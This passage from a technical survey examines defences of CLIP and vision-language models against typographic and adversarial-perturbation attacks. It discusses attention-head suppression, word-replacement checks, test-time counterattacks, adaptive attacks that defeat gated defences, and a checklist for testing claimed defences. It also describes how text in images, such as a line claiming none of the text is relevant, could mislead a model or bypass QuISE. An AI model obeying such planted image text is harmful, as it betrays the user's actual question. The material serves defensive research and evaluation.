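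A follow-up by the same group in November, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, replaces the random directions with learned features. A small network, trained on unlabelled images, describes the heads' outputs as combinations of features, of which only a few are active at once. The method then scores each head in one of two ways. One is the text attribution score above, with features in place of random directions. The other, the Clarity Score, requires no added text. For each feature, it takes the images that activate the feature most and computes

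clarity = average of cos( f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ) ) over all pairs of these images

A feature has high clarity when the pictures it responds to look alike, as with a feature for Siamese cats. Features for writing have lower clarity because they respond to product labels, watermarks and book covers, which have little in common besides the text. In the published examples from ViT-B/16, writing features have a clarity of about 0.25, compared with about 0.7 for object features. The method suppresses attention heads whose average clarity is more than one standard deviation below their layer's average.

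The Clarity Score can fail if the same few words recur in the images used for scoring. CLIP then places those images close together because of the words, so features of the writing look like features of objects. When the images contained only five different words, the score's correlation with the measured effect of suppressing each head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 on ViT-B/16, and from 0.28 to zero on ViT-H/14.

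The November method also has an optional gate, which suppresses a chosen head only on images where it is unusually active. Let φ be the length of the vector that the head adds to the class token, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of φ on images without text. The gate switches the head off when

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

For heads chosen by clarity, the best values of θ ranged from 0.25 to 1.5. If φ followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.5 would switch a head off on 7% of text-free images, and a threshold of 0.25 on 40%, so the gate is not always very selective. The gated version is not strictly label-free, because the researchers chose θ by measuring accuracy on labelled attack images.

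As a control, they switched off the same number of heads at random, 20 times per model. On ImageNet pictures to which an image editor had added signs, billboards and other text, the average result ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9 across the models. Switching off the heads chosen by clarity gained 12.8 to 23.3 points. This beat the best random choice on every model, although by only 0.2 points on the largest.

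### Changing the words in the picture

All the defences so far require access to some part of the model. An operator who uses a closed model can only change the image or the question.

The simplest approach is to find text with text-recognition software and blur it until it is unreadable. Hufe and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-100 with printed labels, and it beat Dyslexify on all five models, with the largest gap being 79.6% to 68.8%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. However, the software has to run on every image, and blurring removes text that a user may need.

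QuISE, the defence that Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, replaces words instead and checks whether the answer depends on them:

1. The model under protection reads the text in the image, and text-recognition software locates it. The model then picks out the words that could affect its answer to the user's question.
2. The system chooses two replacements for each of these words. The model has to confirm that they are irrelevant to both the question and the picture.
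3. An image editor makes two copies of the picture, each with one set of replacements, and the model answers the question on both.
4. If the two answers are valid and agree, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the model's answer to the original image.

Suppose the note on the dog reads "theory" in one copy and "tariff" in the other. When asked about the animal, the system should answer "dog" for both copies. If the question is about the note, the two answers should differ, and the system then uses its answer for the original image, "cat".

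Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on three open models and GPT-4.1-mini, a small closed model from 2025. QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the answers that attacks had made wrong, and spoiled about 1% or less of the answers that were still right. Asking the model to check the image for suspicious text before answering corrected only 19% to 29% and spoiled 2% to 13%.

The protection requires several extra calls to the model for each question. It also depends on a clear test of whether two answers agree, which is easy to define for multiple-choice questions but harder for free-form descriptions.

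### Gains, costs and access

Three small benchmarks recur in this research. Azuma and Matsui's RTA-100 has 1,000 attack images in 100 categories. Materzyńska and colleagues' Disentangling set has fewer than 200 photographs of everyday objects with notes attached, and the PAINT set has about 110.

The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The results for the first three defences use OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and those for the next four are averages over five OpenCLIP models. The "added text" column covers words digitally printed on or edited into images, and the images differ between studies. QuISE's figures in that column are for self-generated attacks on four LVLMs.

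| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT set | Added text | Clean images | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | +10.4 | +34.5 | +5.5 | +2.9 | −12.1 | image and text embeddings |
| PAINT | +6.4 | +10.0 | +8.2 | +15.3 | −1.9 | weights, with fine-tuning |
| Defense-Prefix | +10.8 | +28.7 | +13.6 | +9.6 | −0.6 | text encoder's input; gradients for training |
| Dyslexify | +13.5 | +19.4 | +17.8 | +20.1 | −0.2 | attention heads; labelled images |
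| Concept localisation (July) | +16.5 | +27.3 | +20.0 | +19.3 | −0.6 | attention heads |
| Clarity Score (November) | +14.8 | +36.8 | +15.8 | +17.6 | −1.1 | attention heads |
| Clarity Score with gate | +12.6 | +31.1 | +13.3 | +17.1 | −0.2 | attention heads; labelled attack images |
| QuISE | not tested | not tested | not tested | +21.9 to +46.5 | 0.0 to +0.1 | queries only |

The abstract of the November paper reports an improvement of up to 46.9% and a loss of up to 1% on clean images. The 46.9 figure is in percentage points and comes from a single combination of model and dataset. With heads chosen by clarity and no gate, the accuracy of ViT-H/14 on the Disentangling set rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The smallest gain for this version of the method was 6.4 points, for ViT-L/14 on the PAINT set, and its 95% interval includes zero.

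The choice of images also inflates the highest figure. The published percentages are consistent with a Disentangling set of 160 images, and those in the July paper with a set of 180. Judging by the two papers' baselines, undefended models get 19 or 20 of the extra 20 images right, so these are probably photographs without a misleading note. Including them would reduce the gain to about 42 points.

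The 1% loss is an average over five models. ViT-bigG/14, the largest, lost 3.3 points, and the other four lost between 0.3 and 0.8. The gate reduced the largest model's loss to 0.4 points, but it also lowered the gain on ViT-H/14 from 46.9 points to 38.1.

The learned features have no clear advantage over random directions. The July method gained slightly more than either version of the November method on RTA-100 and the edited ImageNet pictures, which both papers use. An operator who wants to suppress text heads could start with the July method, which is much quicker to set up, and add the gate if the loss on clean images matters.

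Comparisons with Dyslexify depend on whose results are used. On the Disentangling set with ViT-H/14, Hufe and colleagues reported 72.2%, while both later papers measured 53.9%. The table uses Hufe and colleagues' figures.

### When the system has to read

Switching off the text heads makes CLIP much worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues tested this by having each model match pictures of single words to a short list of candidates. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the other four models lost between 12 and 30 points. They advise against using Dyslexify where reading is useful.

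The November paper leaves this drawback to future work. Its gate is unlikely to help, because it switches heads off precisely when an image contains text. An operator could instead keep the heads on only for requests that involve reading, if the software can identify those requests.

QuISE makes this distinction for each question, but imperfectly. On 1,000 questions that required reading text in unattacked images, Qwen2.5-VL with QuISE kept 80.5% of its usual score. With one edited copy and no agreement check, it kept 40.5%. Requiring three copies to agree raised this to 83.2% but corrected slightly fewer attacks. A loss of almost a fifth is still large for a system that handles receipts or road signs. On three datasets where reading was unnecessary, QuISE changed no correct answers to wrong ones in 9,006 predictions.

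### Language models with other vision encoders

Suppressing heads has done little for LVLMs. Liu and colleagues applied their July method to the vision encoders of seven Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 models and tested them on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. The abstract describes "substantial gains", but each model's average improvement was between 0.01 and 1.7 points.

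In the November experiments, suppressing the chosen heads recovered little of the accuracy lost to the attacks. Gemma 3 12B answered 94.6% of the questions correctly on clean images and 49.9% on the easiest attacked set. Suppressing the heads raised its accuracy on the attacked set to 52.3%, recovering about 2 of the 45 points lost. In a separate run, suppressing randomly chosen heads worked just as well on the easy and medium sets. The InternVL3.5 models did not improve at all.

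This is probably because the words still reach the language model through the patches. Hufe and colleagues warn that this can happen with Dyslexify, which protects only the class token. The newer methods disable the chosen heads for every patch, but by the late layers the patches may already contain the words. For an LVLM, the evidence for QuISE is therefore much stronger.

### Instructions and informed attackers

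The attack texts in these tests name wrong answers. None of the papers on Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify, the two label-free methods or QuISE tests longer instructions, such as an order to ignore the user's question. Text heads may well respond to instructions too, since they react more to how writing looks than to what it means. In the November tests on ViT-B/16, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words. But the systems that follow instructions are LVLMs, and suppressing heads has barely worked in them.

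An instruction in the image could also interfere with QuISE. In QuISE's first step, the model reads the text and identifies which words matter, so an attacker might write that none of the text is relevant. If the model follows the instruction, QuISE leaves the text in place and returns the model's answer to the attacked image.

None of these papers tests an attacker who adapts to the defence. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test is not feasible for Dyslexify, because typographic attacks are not differentiable and an attacker cannot optimise them with gradients. But the search for web artifacts described earlier works without gradients, and an attacker could run it against a defended encoder in the same way.

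The November paper lists several attacks worth trying, including heavily warped letters, very low contrast, and text that acts through heads the method has left on. Logos without letters are another option, since text heads and text-recognition software may not respond to them. An attacker with the weights could also target the gate by using gradients to find a faint pixel perturbation that keeps the text heads' activity below the threshold.

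A tester should therefore repeat the search for words, fonts and positions with the defence running, then measure how often the best candidates succeed on images not used in the search.

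## Correcting or detecting attacked images at test time

An operator who cannot retrain the encoder can check or alter each image as it arrives. Several test-time defences have much higher reported robust accuracy than adversarially fine-tuned encoders, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Most of these results come from attacks computed on the undefended encoder. In the few tests where the attack took the defence into account, most of the robustness disappeared.

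### False stability and the counterattack

Weak random noise slightly shifts the embedding of any image. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that it shifts an attacked image's embedding less than a clean one's, an effect they call false stability. For an image x and random noise n, they measure

τ = ‖ f(x+n) − f(x) ‖ / ‖ f(x) ‖

They attribute the effect to PGD having already moved the image along the pixel directions that affect the loss most, while random noise has only a tiny component in any particular direction. This explanation is incomplete, because the point about noise applies equally to clean images. Earlier research on other classifiers also found the reverse, with attacked images more sensitive to weak noise than clean ones. A tester should therefore check for the effect on each new encoder and attack.

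Their defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), uses τ to decide whether to alter an image:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to every pixel value and compute τ.
2. If τ is 0.2 or more, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy copy.
3. If τ is below 0.2, start from the noisy copy and run a few PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from its current position, again within 4/255.
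4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving step j a weight proportional to e²ʲ, and add the result to the image.

With two steps, the starting noise gets 1.6% of the weight, the first step 11.7% and the second 86.7%. The counter-perturbation needs no label, because it only has to move the embedding away from its current position. Su and Balogh object that an embedding can leave the wrong region without moving towards the right one.

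Xing and colleagues tested TTC with CLIP ViT-B/32 on 16 datasets, using ten-step PGD attacks. At 1/255, TTC raised average robust accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered average clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%. Random noise without the counterattack raised robust accuracy to only 3.9%. At 4/255, with five counterattack steps instead of two, average robust accuracy was 20.6% and average clean accuracy was 56.0%, but clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7% to 34.0%.

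The threshold controls the balance between the two kinds of error. At 1/255, raising it to 0.4 increased robust accuracy to 44.5% but cut clean accuracy to 47.8%, while lowering it to 0.1 gave 18.1% robust accuracy and 61.5% clean accuracy. The number of steps is harder to choose because the defender does not know how strong an attack will be. Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps in that case.

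### Using several views

R-TPT (2025) makes 64 altered copies of each image and adjusts the text prompt to make CLIP's predictions on them more confident. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings lie close to others. The prompt adjustment takes most of the computation but seems to contribute little. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured 61.6% accuracy on attacked images with the weighted average alone and 61.9% with the full method.

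Su and Balogh's method, ATAC, leaves the image alone and corrects its embedding. It makes five copies, one flipped horizontally and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. These changes disrupt a pixel perturbation more than they disrupt the picture's content, so the copies' embeddings should lie closer to the correct position. If the shifts from the original to the copies point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity to their mean above 0.85, ATAC treats the image as attacked. It then computes

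f\* = f(x) + 7 · ( average embedding of the copies − f(x) )

The published formula and pseudocode for ATAC subtract in the opposite order, which would move the embedding away from the copies, contrary to Su and Balogh's explanation of the method. Anyone reimplementing ATAC should check the sign.

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, extend the counterattack to two views, the original and one altered copy. Their method, MAC, runs four counterattack steps on each view within 8/255 and averages the predictions. To decide how much of the counter-perturbation to keep, it measures how far another random alteration moves each view's embedding. Calling this distance d, the weight is

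w = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−(d − 0.7)/0.01) )

This weighting, which Kim and Um call soft, is nearly all-or-nothing. A distance of 0.65 gives a weight of 0.7%, and a distance of 0.75 gives 99.3%. Removing the small rotations, shifts and changes of scale reduced accuracy on attacked images from 45.2% to 6.0%.

### Stronger noise and a correction that fits the image

In the drift-gating study of June 2026, Malik and colleagues found that strong enough noise reverses TTC's signal, moving attacked images further than clean ones and separating the two groups more clearly. Their gate adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 and activates a defence only if the embedding moves by more than 0.85. On a larger CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, replacing TTC's test with this gate raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255 stayed at about 70%. The gate also saved computation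 by leaving 90% of clean images untouched.

The signal largely disappears in adversarially trained encoders, including FARE and ΔCLIP, so an operator cannot simply add this gate to one of them. The counterattack itself still had some effect on these encoders in Xing and colleagues' tests. At 1/255, it raised FARE's robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%, though the attack was not designed to get around it.

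*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already compared an image's response to weak noise (4/255) with its response to strong noise (32/255). The method applies a full counterattack if the difference is large and usually a reduced one if it is small. It then averages its predictions over flipped and cropped copies.

ReACT-CLIP, which Malik and colleagues published in August 2026, uses such a comparison to decide how strong the correction should be. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and measures the two shifts of the embedding. From these it computes

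r = (shift under stronger noise − shift under weaker noise) / shift under weaker noise

σ = 0.03 + 0.042 r

The method then averages the embeddings of ten copies with noise of standard deviation σ, and moves the original embedding toward that average by twice the distance between them. σ is 0.072, or about 18/255, if the stronger noise doubles the shift (r = 1), and about 40/255 if it quadruples the shift (r = 3). ReACT-CLIP applies the correction only if the sum of r and a measure of how much a mild alteration changes the class probabilities is at least 0.7.

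This scaling accounts for nearly all of the reported gain at large budgets. At 16/255, robust accuracy was 10.6% with a fixed noise level and 60.5% with the scaled one. But Malik and colleagues fitted the formula for σ to PGD attacks at 1, 4, 8 and 16/255 on one of their 12 test datasets, so the formula suits the kind of attack they then used to test it.

ATAC and ReACT-CLIP correct only the embedding of the whole image, so they would not protect an LVLM that uses patch embeddings. TTC and MAC alter the image itself and could in principle be applied before the image reaches such a model, but their tests cover only classification.

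### When a larger budget does less damage

The table gives average accuracy on CLIP ViT-B/32 under ten-step PGD computed on the undefended encoder. The R-TPT and ATAC rows are from Su and Balogh, the FPT-Noise row is from Deng and colleagues, and the last three are from the ReACT-CLIP study. The datasets vary, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
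|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 60.4% | 50.7% | 33.1% | not reported |
| ATAC | 60.2% | 60.0% | 80.9% | not reported |
| FPT-Noise | 60.4% | 55.1% | not reported | not reported |
| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 5.5% |
| MAC | 66.1% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.8% |

An attacker allowed perturbations of up to 4/255 can also use one of 1/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. Measured robust accuracy does rise for ATAC, MAC and ReACT-CLIP, because the larger perturbations were poorly chosen against these defences. The attack at 1/255 already reduces robust accuracy on these datasets to 60.0% for ATAC and 23.7% for MAC, so their true robust accuracy at 4/255 can be no higher.

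ATAC's result is especially odd because accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Su and Balogh trace this to information the attack leaks. Suppose CLIP mistakes a clean photograph of a dog for a wolf. An untargeted attack still pushes the embedding away from the correct label, "dog". The rotated copies partly undo that push, so the direction from the attacked image to the copies points towards "dog". ATAC follows this direction well past where the embedding started and classifies the image correctly.

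Su and Balogh tested this explanation by changing how much the attack relies on the true label. On six datasets, ATAC's accuracy was 81.4% under the usual attack and 88.7% with a larger budget of half the full pixel range. Accuracy fell to 54.1% when PGD stopped as soon as CLIP made a mistake, to 37.5% when the attack pushed the image away from its own embedding without using labels, and to 35.4% when the attack was targeted. Most of these variants need no knowledge of the defence, so an attacker could weaken ATAC by accident. The targeted result is most relevant to the transfer attacks on commercial models, which also pull an image towards a chosen meaning.

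### Cleaning the image

Older defences process every image the same way, without checking for signs of an attack. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail, including some of the perturbation. In the tests described earlier, it prevented about a third of M-Attack's successes and nearly all adversarial illusions, but most of the illusions worked again once the attacker took compression into account.

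Reducing an image's bit depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Four bits give 16 levels, spaced 17 units apart on the 0–255 scale. If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 4 units crosses a rounding boundary in 4 cases out of 17, and the rounded value then changes by 17 units. The average shift is still 4 units, so rounding makes the perturbation coarser but no smaller on average. At a budget of 16/255, about 94% of 16-unit shifts would cross a boundary, so bit-depth reduction is a doubtful defence against transfer attacks of that size.

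Diffusion-based cleaning adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to remove it, in the hope of removing the adversarial perturbation too. Deng and colleagues credit such methods with the best robustness among ways of cleaning images, but both their paper and the drift-gating study describe these methods as slow. Any such method should have to outperform noise alone, which in the drift-gating study raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 60.5% when uniform noise of up to 48/255 was used, while clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to about 65.5%.

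### Detection by comparing embeddings

An operator can also reject suspicious images instead of correcting them. MirrorCheck, a detector by Fares and colleagues, uses the caption that a large vision-language model (LVLM) writes for an image. An image generator draws a new picture from the caption, and an image encoder embeds both pictures so they can be compared. If an attack has made the LVLM describe a photograph of a motorboat as a field of sheep, the two embeddings should be far apart.

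This depends on the comparison encoder still recognising the motorboat. If the detector uses one of the public CLIP encoders that served as surrogates for the attack, or a close relative, the attacked photograph may match the generated sheep quite well. Tests should therefore include images attacked with the detector's own encoder among the surrogates. They should also include clean images, because an incomplete caption can produce a picture very different from the original.

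The noise tests above can also detect attacks. Among images that CLIP classified correctly before any attack, ReACT-CLIP's test wrongly flagged 4.6% of the clean versions and missed 6.8% of the versions attacked at 1/255. It missed almost none at 4/255 or more. An attacker who knows the test could try to stay below its threshold.

### Misleading gradients

A gradient attack can fail because its gradients are useless, even when a successful perturbation exists. In the simplest case, the defence rounds pixel values. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves the image. The measured robust accuracy then equals the clean accuracy, even though other perturbations would still fool the model.

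Yes-or-no gates create the same kind of flat regions. Random noise makes the gradient change from one run to the next, and a long series of processing steps can make it vanish or become unstable. Most of the tests above have a more basic problem, because the attack follows the gradients of undefended CLIP and uses no information about the defence.

An adaptive attack treats the encoder and its defence as a single system D. With r for the system's random choices, it looks for the perturbation that solves

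max over |δ| ≤ ε of the average over r of L( D(x+δ, r), y )

In practice, the tester modifies ordinary PGD by replacing the gates with smooth functions, using a simple approximation to supply a gradient for steps that have none (such as rounding), and averaging the gradient over many random draws. The tester uses these approximations only to find the perturbation, and must score the finished image on the real defence.

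### What remains after an adaptive attack

Su and Balogh attacked both ATAC and TTC in this way at 4/255, replacing each gate with a steep but smooth curve. One strategy triggers the defence and steers its correction towards a wrong label. The other tries to make CLIP misclassify the image while keeping ATAC's correction switched off. The first strategy worked better. For MAC, Kim and Um ran the complete defence in the forward pass but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged.

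| Defence | Attack ignores the defence | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| ATAC | 79.7% | 7.7% |
| MAC | 45.2% | 17.5% |

The figures for TTC and ATAC are averages of the published results for six datasets. Su and Balogh's own averages differ slightly, at 76.7% before and 7.2% after for ATAC. They list a counterattack budget of 2/255 for TTC, half its usual value, which may have weakened TTC. The remaining accuracies are upper limits. The attacks on ATAC took only ten steps, and the approximation used against MAC is crude, so a better attack could lower both.

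Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining robustness as nontrivial and count the attack's longer running time as a further benefit, but 0.65 seconds per image would not deter an attacker. Adversarial fine-tuning is a better comparison, because its tests already attack the defended weights. On the same six datasets, PMG-AFT scored 7.6% at 4/255, almost the same as ATAC under the adaptive attack. ATAC's advantage is on clean images, where it averaged 57.3% and PMG-AFT 34.1%. However, this version of PMG-AFT was trained on TinyImageNet, and the larger fine-tuned encoders described earlier are much more robust.

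The main papers on the other methods report no results against adaptive attacks. Deng and colleagues state that the attacker in their tests knows CLIP's weights but not FPT-Noise, and Malik and colleagues make the same assumption for ReACT-CLIP. The drift-gating study argues that this assumption is appropriate because the gate only detects attacks and the defences work on the original image. But an image that fools CLIP and keeps the gate closed gets no correction, so the gate is an obvious target.

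Kim and Um report a misleading figure of 36.2% for R-TPT under a "MAC-adaptive" attack. The attack was designed against MAC, so the figure does not measure how R-TPT would perform against an attack designed against R-TPT.

Tests with an uninformed attacker still have some value. Someone who downloads CLIP, computes a perturbation and uploads the image without feedback may well fail against a defence they don't know about. But this protection lasts only while the attacker remains uninformed, and an attacker who can submit images repeatedly will notice the failures.

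### Independent tests of the same defence

Other teams have rerun TTC more often than any other defence, and their results vary widely. Xing and colleagues' results at 4/255 average 16.7% on nine datasets that Kim and Um also used. Kim and Um measured an average of 6.8% on the same datasets with 100 PGD steps instead of ten. The longer attack may not be the only cause of the difference, because Kim and Um used TTC's default settings, which may have meant fewer counterattack steps.

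The contrast is even greater on larger encoders. Kim and Um's study and the drift-gating study both tested TTC on a ViT-L/14 model against 100-step PGD at 4/255, using the same eight datasets. TTC's robust accuracy was 4.3% in Kim and Um's study and 69.7% in the drift-gating study. Kim and Um used OpenAI's CLIP, while the drift-gating study used a model trained on DataComp-1B, with five counterattack steps and a weaker noise probe chosen for the best overall results. A threshold of 0.2 may suit one combination of encoder and noise but almost never trigger the counterattack in another. Published settings may therefore not work on a different encoder, even one with the same architecture.

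### Checking a claimed defence

A tester can run the following checks in order, starting with the quickest. Every attack should target the complete defended system. If a defence fails an early check, its robust accuracy isn't meaningful until the tester has tried a stronger attack.

1. **Raise the budget.** Test at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32/255, then with no limit on pixel changes. Accuracy should never rise, and it should fall to about zero once the attacker can replace the whole picture. At each budget, report the worst result from that budget and all smaller ones.
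2. **Add attack steps and restarts.** Compare 10, 100 and 1,000 steps from several starting points, and count an image as fooled if any of the attempts succeeds. A supposedly stronger attack that does less damage is a warning sign. FPT-Noise, for instance, scored 55.1% under ten-step PGD and 56.9% under AutoAttack on the same datasets.
3. **Try an attack without gradients.** If Square or another query-based attack beats PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack includes Square, but this does not help if the attack runs on undefended CLIP, as it did in the ReACT-CLIP tests.
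4. **Build an adaptive attack.** Try both luring and avoiding the correction, and include label-free and targeted objectives. Increase the number of random draws until the result stops changing. For a detector, count a success only if the image fools the model and also passes the detector.
5. **Measure the cost per image.** On one graphics card, Su and Balogh timed undefended CLIP at 3.6 seconds per 1,000 images, ATAC at 18, TTC at 21 and R-TPT at 916. Kim and Um found that MAC took nearly twice as long as TTC. For a gated defence, the tester should also time a batch in which every image triggers the correction, because an attacker can send exactly that.
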